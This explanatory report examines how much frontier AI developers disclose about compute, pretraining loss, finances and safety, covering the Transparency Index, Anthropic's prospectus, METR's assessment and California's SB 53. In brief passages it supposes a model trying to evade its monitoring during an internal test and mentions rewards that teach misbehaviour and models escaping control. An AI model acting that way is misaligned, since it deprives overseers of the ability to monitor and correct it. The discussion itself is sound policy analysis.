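The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers well-known companies. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities score each company on 100 indicators, which are in effect yes-or-no questions about its most important model. One is whether the company discloses how much compute it used in the final training run. The company gets one point for each "yes."

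*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition of the index, which has 34 indicators on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on how people use it. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. After settling their disagreements, they sent each company its provisional score and invited corrections. Scores rose by almost 10 points on average during this stage, about a quarter of the final average, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into answering academics' questions.

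| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other six |

Much of the rise in scores in 2024 came from asking companies for information in a form that made a refusal visible, which nobody had done before. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each that year, and several revealed for the first time how much compute they had used. So at least some of the earlier silence had not been a firm policy.

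Even published information can be hard to find. For the six companies that sent no report in 2025, the researchers searched for information themselves and also used an AI agent. The agent found relevant material the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found material the agent had missed on 8. A company may therefore have published something on a subject even if an outsider finds nothing about it in the company's main documents.

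### Little on compute, especially from the big spenders

Nine of the indicators concern compute. They cover the compute used in the final training run, the total including experiments, the hardware, the energy, and how the company divides its compute between teams. Another indicator covers the cost of building the model. Outsiders could learn much of what they want to know about the size of an AGI programme from this information, but companies mostly do not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points for resources, a category that also includes training data. Mistral, a French developer, and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored none. Nine of the 13 companies disclosed who provided their compute, but outsiders cannot infer the amount from the name of a cloud company.

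Some companies have become less open about the computation and energy they use. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model took 6 × 10²³ operations, and gave a range for the electricity used. In 2025 it disclosed neither, although it was still one of the three highest scorers. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), ten of the 13 companies published none of the main facts about energy, carbon emissions or water.

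The companies that spend the most on AI were not the most open. IBM scored 95, and the top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) averaged 78. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and xAI tied for last with 14. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. The top three all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. These three also aren't competing to build the most capable model, so a rival would learn less from what they disclose. Thirteen companies are too few to show which of these explanations matters most.

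### How much of the fall in 2025 was real

The average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the researchers had changed the test. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were altered and 55 were new. Some of the altered ones became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by loosely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for after the model's initial training.

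The mix of companies had changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index for the first time and averaged only about 21. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about 6 points, from about 55 in 2024 to about 49 in 2025. Among those nine, Mistral dropped from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31, and OpenAI by 14 points. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost 6 points or fewer, while IBM and Writer gained a lot.

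The stricter indicators could account for some or all of the remaining 6 points. To find out, someone would have to score the 2025 disclosures on the 2024 indicators, or at least compare scores on the nine indicators that did not change. But other evidence also suggests that disclosure got worse. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model of 2025, and British lawmakers complained that Google published its Gemini 2.5 report late. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. The decline was probably real, though much smaller than 17 points for a typical company.

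The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a broader annual review, repeats that edition's finding but adds no new scores. The 2025 scores cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and both companies have since replaced those models several times.

### What the laboratories stopped publishing

The most important change in disclosure came before the index began. In 2020 OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's parameter count (175 billion), described the training data and estimated the training compute. In March 2023 its technical report on GPT-4 left out all of this, along with the hardware and the training method, so readers learned almost nothing about what it had taken to build the model. The report still included many test results showing what the model could do. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive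 landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition mattered more at the time.

DeepMind had a stronger tradition of publishing than most companies. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former researchers, that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Papers on generative AI that managers considered strategic had to wait six months, and staff said the company had become reluctant to publish work that would help rivals or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs. DeepMind still publishes a great deal, but if these accounts are accurate, its papers are a biased sample, and anyone judging its progress from them would miss some of its most important ideas and least flattering results. Six months is also a long time in this field. Anthropic, for example, released Fable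 5 in June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.1, two months later.

### Voluntary figures in autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the leading laboratories began to publish figures on how fast their research was going. They were discussing whether to slow down AI development together, which would require an agreed way to measure its pace.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, and outsiders can't repeat the exercise. An increase that large probably reflects a real change, but the exact figure depends on how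 the rater distinguishes leading a piece of work from helping with it.

Anthropic had already assessed the same thing in its February risk report, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). One problem was that the survey of how staff used the model was small, and its wording made the answers hard to interpret.

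METR then got a much closer look between August and October, when Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, but did not let it try the unreleased models. METR's staff mostly concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. A summary by the non-profit Globaia adds that METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and that it was comparing against the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

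METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to tell readers about redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that the evidence exists and that an outside organisation has examined it. METR's role resembled that of the confidential inspector in the race model, except that METR had no power to demand documents or act on what it read.

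Two versions of another report show how redaction can make a figure less precise. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's central estimate in the private version was only just below 2, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it would also have been consistent with a speed-up of 1.3, and readers had no way to check the figure later.

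Google DeepMind used different measures. Decrypt reported in October, in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", that the laboratory's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate and that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The 88% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 26%, because one counts code changes and the other counts pieces of research. Anthropic may have been speeding up while Google DeepMind was not, or the two may have been in similar positions and counted differently.

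### OpenAI's loss figures

On November 22 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, released in 2022. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. To measure the loss, researchers give the model text that it has not trained on, in this case a sample of OpenAI's own code. They record the probability the model assigned to each correct next piece and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that was always certain and right would have a loss of 0.

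Laboratories had treated such curves as secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who accepted that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He proposed that laboratories agree on limits to loss and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI was also raising money that autumn, and a chart showing rapid progress may appeal to investors.

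The chart does show rapid progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The calculation excludes OpenAI's newest unreleased model.

This does not necessarily mean that AI had begun to speed up AI research. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated ideas at once. On this account, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up. The data fit this explanation quite well. Mowshowitz noted that loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more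 capable. He also relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the bend in the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this, but OpenAI admitted that its sample of text was small.

We can't tell from the published losses alone whether the catching-up explanation is right or there was a general acceleration. Data from other companies would help, since they are unlikely to have had the same two-year problem at the same time. Within two weeks, Anthropic released its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which described the release as "responding in kind". One disclosure led to another, roughly as the unraveling models predict, though Anthropic had also been under public pressure to follow OpenAI.

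Anthropic's loss curve also bends downwards in 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reproduced the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss stayed at 0.279 for three successive models between June 2024 and February 2025, had fallen to 0.250 by April 2026, and was 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. This weakens the idea that OpenAI's curve reflects only its own earlier troubles. OpenAI's latest released model had a loss of 0.761, but the two companies tested on different texts, so their losses can't be compared to judge which model was better.

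Anthropic also included three models that it had not released. The one from August had a loss of 0.238, practically the same as Fable 5.2's. The one from November had a loss of 0.225, and Kaplan confirmed that it was the strongest model the company was using internally. On Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many tests, this model scored 186.3 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, a larger gap than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Outsiders have this unusually direct evidence about internal deployment only because Anthropic decided to publish it.

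### What loss leaves out

Loss measures only the first stage of training. Afterwards companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for doing them well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, singles out OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss but very different abilities. The figures that Kaplan used to make this point include two more of OpenAI's models:

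| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Someone who saw only the losses would have picked GPT-4.5 as the best of the four, but it came third. The steep decline of 2026 has the reverse problem. According to 机器之心, METR found that capability scores had sped up far less than loss had, so a sevenfold change in one does not mean a sevenfold change in the other.

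Kaplan also objects that a limit based on loss could change how companies behave. They might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. They could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing how they end a training run, since customers don't pay for a low loss. Hiding a model's abilities would be harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. No rule currently depends on loss figures, so companies have little reason to inflate them, and outsiders can probably trust them more than they could under such a limit.

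## Company accounts and stock market filings

Company accounts and stock market filings are the best public evidence about the money in an AGI programme. A company that misstates them risks lawsuits and prosecution, and an independent auditor checks the annual figures. But legislators designed these documents for shareholders, lenders and tax collectors, and each one covers a legal company, whose boundaries rarely match those of a research programme.

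### DeepMind's British accounts

DeepMind Technologies Limited, the London company that Google bought in 2014, files accounts every year at Companies House, the British public register. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 shows turnover of £1,325 million, all of it from other Alphabet companies in return for research. Expenses were £1,114 million, and profit after tax was £174 million.

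DeepMind bills the rest of Alphabet for its costs plus a margin, so Alphabet in effect decides how much DeepMind earns, and DeepMind's profit doesn't measure how well its research went. Turnover was about 10% above expenses in 2023 and 19% above them in 2024, but that increase could easily reflect a change in the group's internal prices.

DeepMind's expenses are also hard to interpret. They fell by £277 million in 2024, although staff and related costs rose from £826 million to £1,012 million. Its other expenses therefore fell from about £564 million to £102 million. The directors explain only that other Alphabet companies charged it less. Perhaps those companies stopped billing DeepMind for computing, but the accounts don't give enough detail to tell.

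DeepMind has no employees of its own because other Alphabet companies employ the staff and pass on the cost. According to FutureSearch, none of the accounts from 2019 to 2024 says how many people this covers. £1,012 million would pay for about 3,400 people at £300,000 each a year, or about 2,000 at £500,000.

DeepMind's tangible assets were worth £176,000, all of it furniture and fittings. It had already written down the value of its computers, which originally cost £709,000, to zero. It bought 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating in 2024, an average of about 0.84 megawatts. Even if the offices had used none of it, that would power only several hundred modern AI chips, and training a frontier model takes many thousands. The computers that train DeepMind's models are therefore not in these accounts, and readers can't use the accounts to estimate how many there are.

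A British subsidiary can legally leave out its cash flows and its dealings with other wholly owned companies in the group if the parent publishes accounts for the whole group. Those dealings make up nearly all of DeepMind's business.

DeepMind's legal company is distinct from the laboratory. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to form Google DeepMind, but the company's directors reported that this "had no impact on the operations of the company". The company had two directors in 2024, and neither was Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory.

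The accounts also come out months after the year they cover. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers 2023, has a Companies House stamp dated September 27, 2024, almost nine months after the year ended. Private companies have nine months to file, so the deadline for the 2025 accounts was the end of September 2026.

The accounts are most useful for showing how much DeepMind has depended on its parent. In 2019 Google wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it, and a capital contribution of £1,115 million still appears in the accounts. Google has also promised in writing to keep supporting the company for at least a year after each set of accounts.

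### What Alphabet's annual report adds

Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report that American law requires of listed companies, divides the business into Google Services, Google Cloud and a group of smaller ventures called Other Bets. It gives no separate results for DeepMind. It includes the cost of developing general AI models in another category, "Alphabet-level activities", which lost $9.2 billion in 2023, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. Alphabet says these losses came mainly from shared AI research, including researchers' pay and computing.

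This is probably the closest thing to an official figure for Google's AGI programme, but it could be too high, because the category also includes philanthropy, head office costs and some fines. It could also be too low, because Alphabet puts only "certain" AI research there, and work that goes straight into products may appear under Google Services or Google Cloud. Alphabet's total research and development budget of $61.1 billion is more complete, but it also covers phones, video software and self-driving cars.

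The year-to-year changes in these figures are more informative than their size. The Alphabet-level loss grew by 15% in 2024, while DeepMind's turnover fell by 13%, so anyone following the programme through the company's accounts would have thought the programme was shrinking. DeepMind's expenses that year, about $1.4 billion, were less than a seventh of the Alphabet-level loss.

Accounting rules require a company to divide its results the way its top decision-maker sees them, so a reorganisation can change what the public learns. At Alphabet, the decision-maker is the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Alphabet counted DeepMind among its Other Bets until 2023, when it moved the lab into the Alphabet-level category. The company reports pay separately from other costs for Google Services and Google Cloud, but not for Alphabet-level activities, so readers can't separate the cost of researchers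 from the cost of chips.

DeepMind has never had to write a prospectus for outside investors. It sold itself to Google, which Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) called "a parent company that prints cash". Anthropic had to explain its finances at length before it could sell shares, though its 2025 revenue was only about 1% of Alphabet's.

### OpenAI's tax returns and leaked accounts

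OpenAI began as a charity, so its annual returns are public, and outsiders could use them to compare donations with pledges. Donors gave roughly $130 million, or 13% of the $1 billion announced in 2015, so the announcement was a poor guide to what the laboratory could spend.

The early returns were also quite detailed. They showed that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, and that it paid Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, more than $1.9 million in 2016. Alphabet's shareholders have never had such a clear breakdown of DeepMind's costs.

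OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed more money. Unlike the original charity, that arm does not file public returns, so the public can learn less about OpenAI's finances. The charity's return for 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, shows revenue of about $45,000. *The Information*, a technology news outlet, later reported that OpenAI had lost around $540 million that year. Both figures can be right because they describe different legal entities.

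Since then, most public knowledge of OpenAI's finances has come from leaked documents meant for investors. In autumn 2025, *The Information* published figures for the first half of that year. OpenAI had revenue of $4.3 billion, spent $6.7 billion on research and development, and made an operating loss of $7.8 billion. Its net loss was $13.5 billion, but more than half of that came from a change in the estimated value of investors' rights and involved no spending.

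A leak like this can be as accurate as a public filing if the figures come from the same accounts. But readers get only the figures a journalist printed, without the notes that explain them, and they don't know why the source leaked the figures. They also may not get a leak for the next period.

Annualized revenue is even less reliable. It is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and no auditor checks it. In September 2026, several outlets put OpenAI's at $70 billion. Axios's "OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported" corrected this in October. According to its sources, the higher figure counted sales through partners in full. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the developer receives $60 of it, the developer's revenue is $100 if the sale is counted in full and $60 if only the developer's share is counted. Accounting rules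 allow either method, depending on who controls the service before the customer gets it. Anthropic reports the full amount, so the two companies' revenues are not directly comparable.

*The Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. The Next Web had reported revenue of $10 billion between July and September, or $40 billion a year. These figures could all be correct, but none of them shows how much OpenAI spent. The Next Web also reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for that quarter, which implies costs of about $21 billion, not counting whatever OpenAI excluded from the adjusted figure. It is unknown how much of this went to research.

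If an AI company listed on the stock market, outsiders could read about its finances in a prospectus instead of relying on leaks. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had all filed confidential draft prospectuses by June, and that investors now expect OpenAI to list in 2027. The regulator may therefore hold a detailed account of OpenAI's finances that the public will not see for months, or will never see if the company decides not to list.

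### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on October 26, is 318 pages long. Its cover states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the contents. SEC staff read such documents and ask questions about them, but they don't audit the company's accounts. Investors rely on the auditor and the company's fear of being sued to keep the accounts accurate.

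Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing on November 2 added the third quarter. The table combines the two filings, with some quarterly figures calculated by subtraction.

| 2026, billions of dollars | January–March | April–June | July–September |
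|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The first version stopped at the end of June, just after Anthropic's first profitable quarter. Some people accused the company of hiding worse results from July to September. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, because Anthropic had only had 26 days since the end of September to prepare figures to the standard of a prospectus. The company published those figures a week later, more than two weeks before the shares began trading. Still, a reader of the first version would have thought the company had just become profitable.

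Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, attribute Anthropic's third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost far more than capacity under long contracts, and to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with shares. Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so buying this much at short notice suggests it had underestimated its needs.

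Anthropic reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but this figure has almost nothing to do with spending. Of the total, $94.3 billion came from convertible notes and similar contracts, which are loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed became worth more, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss. Its operating loss for the period was only $1.3 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

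Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out the donations and the cost of paying staff in shares. For the third quarter, Sacra puts the adjusted margin at 15% and the unadjusted margin at −3%. The adjusted figure may help investors judge the underlying business, but it understates the cost of the AGI programme, because AI companies pay their researchers largely in shares.

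### How much compute Anthropic has promised to buy

The S-1 also shows how large Anthropic expects to become. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) found $417 billion of compute commitments starting in 2026 and 2027, some lasting as long as 20 years, and another $125 billion to $150 billion starting between 2028 and 2031. Mowshowitz and Parekh read the same filing and put the total at roughly $800 billion.

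These careful readers of a public document disagree by more than $200 billion about a figure in it, probably because they counted different things. Forlini separately lists $125.2 billion of rent, before interest, for Anthropic Direct, a plan under which partners will build and run data centres and Anthropic will lease the equipment inside them. Strauss and O'Reilly mention $161 billion of equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom. Some of these sums may overlap.

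None of these totals shows how much compute Anthropic has today. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the filing does not show how much of the contracted capacity has been delivered or is in use. It also doesn't break down by company what Anthropic pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or what it earns through their marketplaces, which together bring in more than 40% of its revenue. SEC rules require a company to file any contract on which its business substantially depends. Anthropic had not yet filed its compute contracts with these three companies when Strauss and O'Reilly wrote on November 3.

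### Research and customer service in one figure

The compute expense is the most frustrating entry for anyone trying to measure AGI research, because it combines the cost of developing new models and the cost of running finished ones for customers in a single figure. Sacra therefore warns that revenue per dollar of compute does not measure how profitable it is to serve customers.

Before Anthropic's filing, 22V Research (2026) expected investors to look closely at training costs and said most of them also wanted to see the average price of a million tokens. A token is a small piece of text or other data that a model processes, and customers pay mostly by the token. In the filing, Strauss and O'Reilly found neither the number of tokens Anthropic sold nor its revenue and costs per token. They contrast this with oil and gas companies, which the SEC requires to report production, average prices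 and the average cost of producing a barrel.

In the simplest disclosure models, investors punish companies that withhold this kind of information, but Anthropic's share sale still broke records. Investors may have assumed the undisclosed figures were average and decided the shares were worth buying anyway. They may also have accepted that publishing detailed costs would help competitors.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how compute spending in 2025 was split between research and serving customers. It started from figures in *The Information*: $4.5 billion of revenue, $4.1 billion spent on training models and a gross margin of 40%. That margin means that serving customers cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Adding the two costs gives $6.8 billion of compute, about 60% of it for research. This treats the whole cost of serving customers as compute, which is only roughly true.

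Outsiders can check the leak against the S-1. Audited revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, very close to the leaked figure. Compute expense for the first nine months of 2025 was $4.381 billion, so the estimated total implies that Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion in the last three months. That is plausible, since it spent $3.4 billion in the next quarter. The total therefore looks sound, but the S-1 isn't enough to confirm how Anthropic divided it.

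The 60% is probably too high for 2026. Revenue in the first nine months was seven times that of all of 2025, so customers have probably been using a larger share of the compute. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in those months. Research cost $11.3 billion if it took 60% of that and $5.6 billion if it took 30%, a difference larger than Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

Companies can publish a breakdown of their spending if they want to or have to. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI could divide their spending into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but it could not separate out even staff costs for Anthropic.

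The compute figure will also become harder to compare over time. Anthropic has mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the cost as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, and it accounts for these leases more like investments, spreading the cost over several years. The same chips doing the same work may therefore affect reported profits differently in 2027, and readers could mistake this accounting change for a change in the programme.

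### What the prospectus reveals about models and control

A prospectus shows a company's sales and costs. A model that staff use but customers can't buy appears in the accounts only as part of the compute and salary bills. Kaplan posted the capability scores for Anthropic's unreleased models on December 4, fifteen days after the shares began trading. The company did not have to include such scores in its S-1, even though investors might have paid more for the shares if they had known how strong the next model was.

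The S-1 is better evidence of Anthropic's aims. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, which the company calls "closing the loop", and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Such claims carry more weight in a prospectus than in an interview with a chief executive, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. But a prospectus is also meant to sell shares, and the possibility of self-improving AI helps to justify a very high share price.

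Parekh counted 94 pages of risks in the filing, more than a quarter of the document. Lawyers list every danger they can think of, because a company that has warned investors about something is harder to sue when it happens. The length of the list therefore indicates little about how likely any of the dangers are. Mowshowitz complained that the filing mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary business matter. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to give up profit for safety.

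Outsiders also learned who could stop Anthropic from going ahead with a project. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. On other matters that go to a shareholder vote, the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Outsiders can now read these rules, but they still can't tell whether the trustees would be willing to oppose the founders or would know enough about the company's work to do so in time.

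### Secrets in other companies' filings

A private company's contracts can become public through the other party's filings. While Anthropic was still private, it agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, whose AI business owns a large data centre in Tennessee called Colossus. SpaceX was about to list on the stock market, and it disclosed in its registration document that Anthropic would pay about $15 billion a year. Anthropic had no duty to publish this figure, but SpaceX did because a customer of that size mattered a great deal to potential investors.

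The public learned about one of Anthropic's largest costs months before Anthropic published any accounts. According to Forlini, the S-1 later showed that the two companies signed a series of deals between May and October worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. A larger compute contract is more likely to matter to the supplier's investors, so the supplier is more likely to disclose it. A programme could make disclosure less likely by spreading its orders over many suppliers or by buying only from very large ones.

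Investors' accounts can also reveal information about the companies they own stakes in. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and has to include a share of OpenAI's results in its own. In October 2025, Microsoft reported that OpenAI's losses had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in one quarter. OpenAI had published nothing about that quarter, but its total loss can be estimated from Microsoft's figure. The loss was about $11.5 billion if Microsoft's share was 27%, the stake it held after OpenAI's restructuring in October. It was about $9.5 billion if the share was 32.5%, the stake Microsoft held before recent funding rounds diluted it.

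How much an investor reveals depends on its size and on how it groups its figures. Alphabet had a gain of $99 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that most of it came from Anthropic and SpaceX, but that it was unclear how much each had contributed. Amazon was more specific in the same season, naming Anthropic as the source of a $9.5 billion gain.

Business partners often know more than they publish. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell competing AI products, may "gain insight" into its need for compute and use it in planning their own strategies, as Forlini reported. Some of a company's most important rivals may therefore already have a good idea of its compute use, so the argument that publishing the figure would help rivals depends on which rivals are meant. Keeping Anthropic's figure secret would still withhold it from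 OpenAI and the public.

### Why investors come first

A central question in securities law is whether a fact is material. The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In 1988 it added that the materiality of an event that may or may not happen depends on both how probable the event is and how large its effect on the company would be. DeepMind's auditor uses a test similar to the 1976 one, treating an error as material if it "could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of users".

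The public could weigh the same risk differently. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion runs an experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would bankrupt it and do $20 trillion of damage to other people. The expected loss to shareholders is $200 million, or 0.01% of the company's value, which hardly seems important to someone deciding whether to buy the shares. The expected loss to everyone else is $2 billion. If the damage to other people were ten times as large, their expected loss would rise to $20 billion, but the shareholders' would still be $200 million, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth.

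Pension funds own shares in most of the economy, so the wider damage would hurt them too. A reasonable investor with such broad holdings would arguably want to know about the experiment. But the usual test for disclosure concerns the value of one company's shares, and a company's lawyers have no reason to prefer a broader test.

The threshold for what matters in a company's accounts also rises with its size. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb that an error below about 5% of profit is probably too small to matter, although the SEC's staff have warned against relying on it alone. Alphabet's profit before tax was $158.8 billion in 2025, and 5% of that is $7.9 billion, far more than Anthropic's revenue for the year.

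American companies have no general duty to publish everything that would interest investors, so even a material fact can stay secret for a time. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule merely because a company kept silent; they must show that the silence made some other statement misleading. The law is stricter about registration documents, where a company is liable for omitting a material fact that the form requires. Anthropic's S-1 may therefore remain more revealing than much of what the company publishes after it is listed.

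Shareholders' interests and public safety sometimes coincide. Since 2023, listed companies have generally had to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. If someone stole the weights of Anthropic's best model, the company would probably have to report it, because the thief could copy its main product. If the same model tried to evade its monitoring during an internal test and staff stopped it, shareholders would have lost nothing, so the company could reasonably decide the event was not material. Safety researchers might well consider the second event more important.

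Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to set standard definitions for AI companies to use, starting with "token", so that investors can compare costs across the industry. Under their proposal, outsiders would learn much more about the size of AGI programmes and whether the spending is likely to pay off. They would learn little about how carefully a company tests its models, since the SEC exists to protect investors.

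## AI disclosure laws and the reports made under them

Anthropic's prospectus gave investors a lot of information about the company's finances and little about how it tests its models. Newer AI laws require developers to report on dangers to the public, but the two American ones, in California and New York, don't require them to disclose what a programme costs or how much compute it uses. California's law applies now, New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union's AI Act has covered the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Much of the most useful information reported under these laws goes to a government office that must keep it confidential.

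### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law calls such a model a frontier model and its maker a frontier developer. Models trained with less compute are not covered, however capable they are. The law places more duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of any company that controls them, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

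| What the company must disclose | Which companies | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risks, reviewed every year | Large | The public |
| Basic facts about each new model at release, such as its intended uses | All | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments and their results at release, and how far outside evaluators took part | Large | The public |
| Summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
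| Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery | All | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

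SB 53 requires each company's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law lets each company write its own safety standard, and the state can fine the company for not following it. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore compare a company's conduct with its promises and see when the promises change, but the comparison is less useful when the framework contains few commitments.

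Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a fine, which is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue between July and September 2026 averaged about $1 million every eight minutes.

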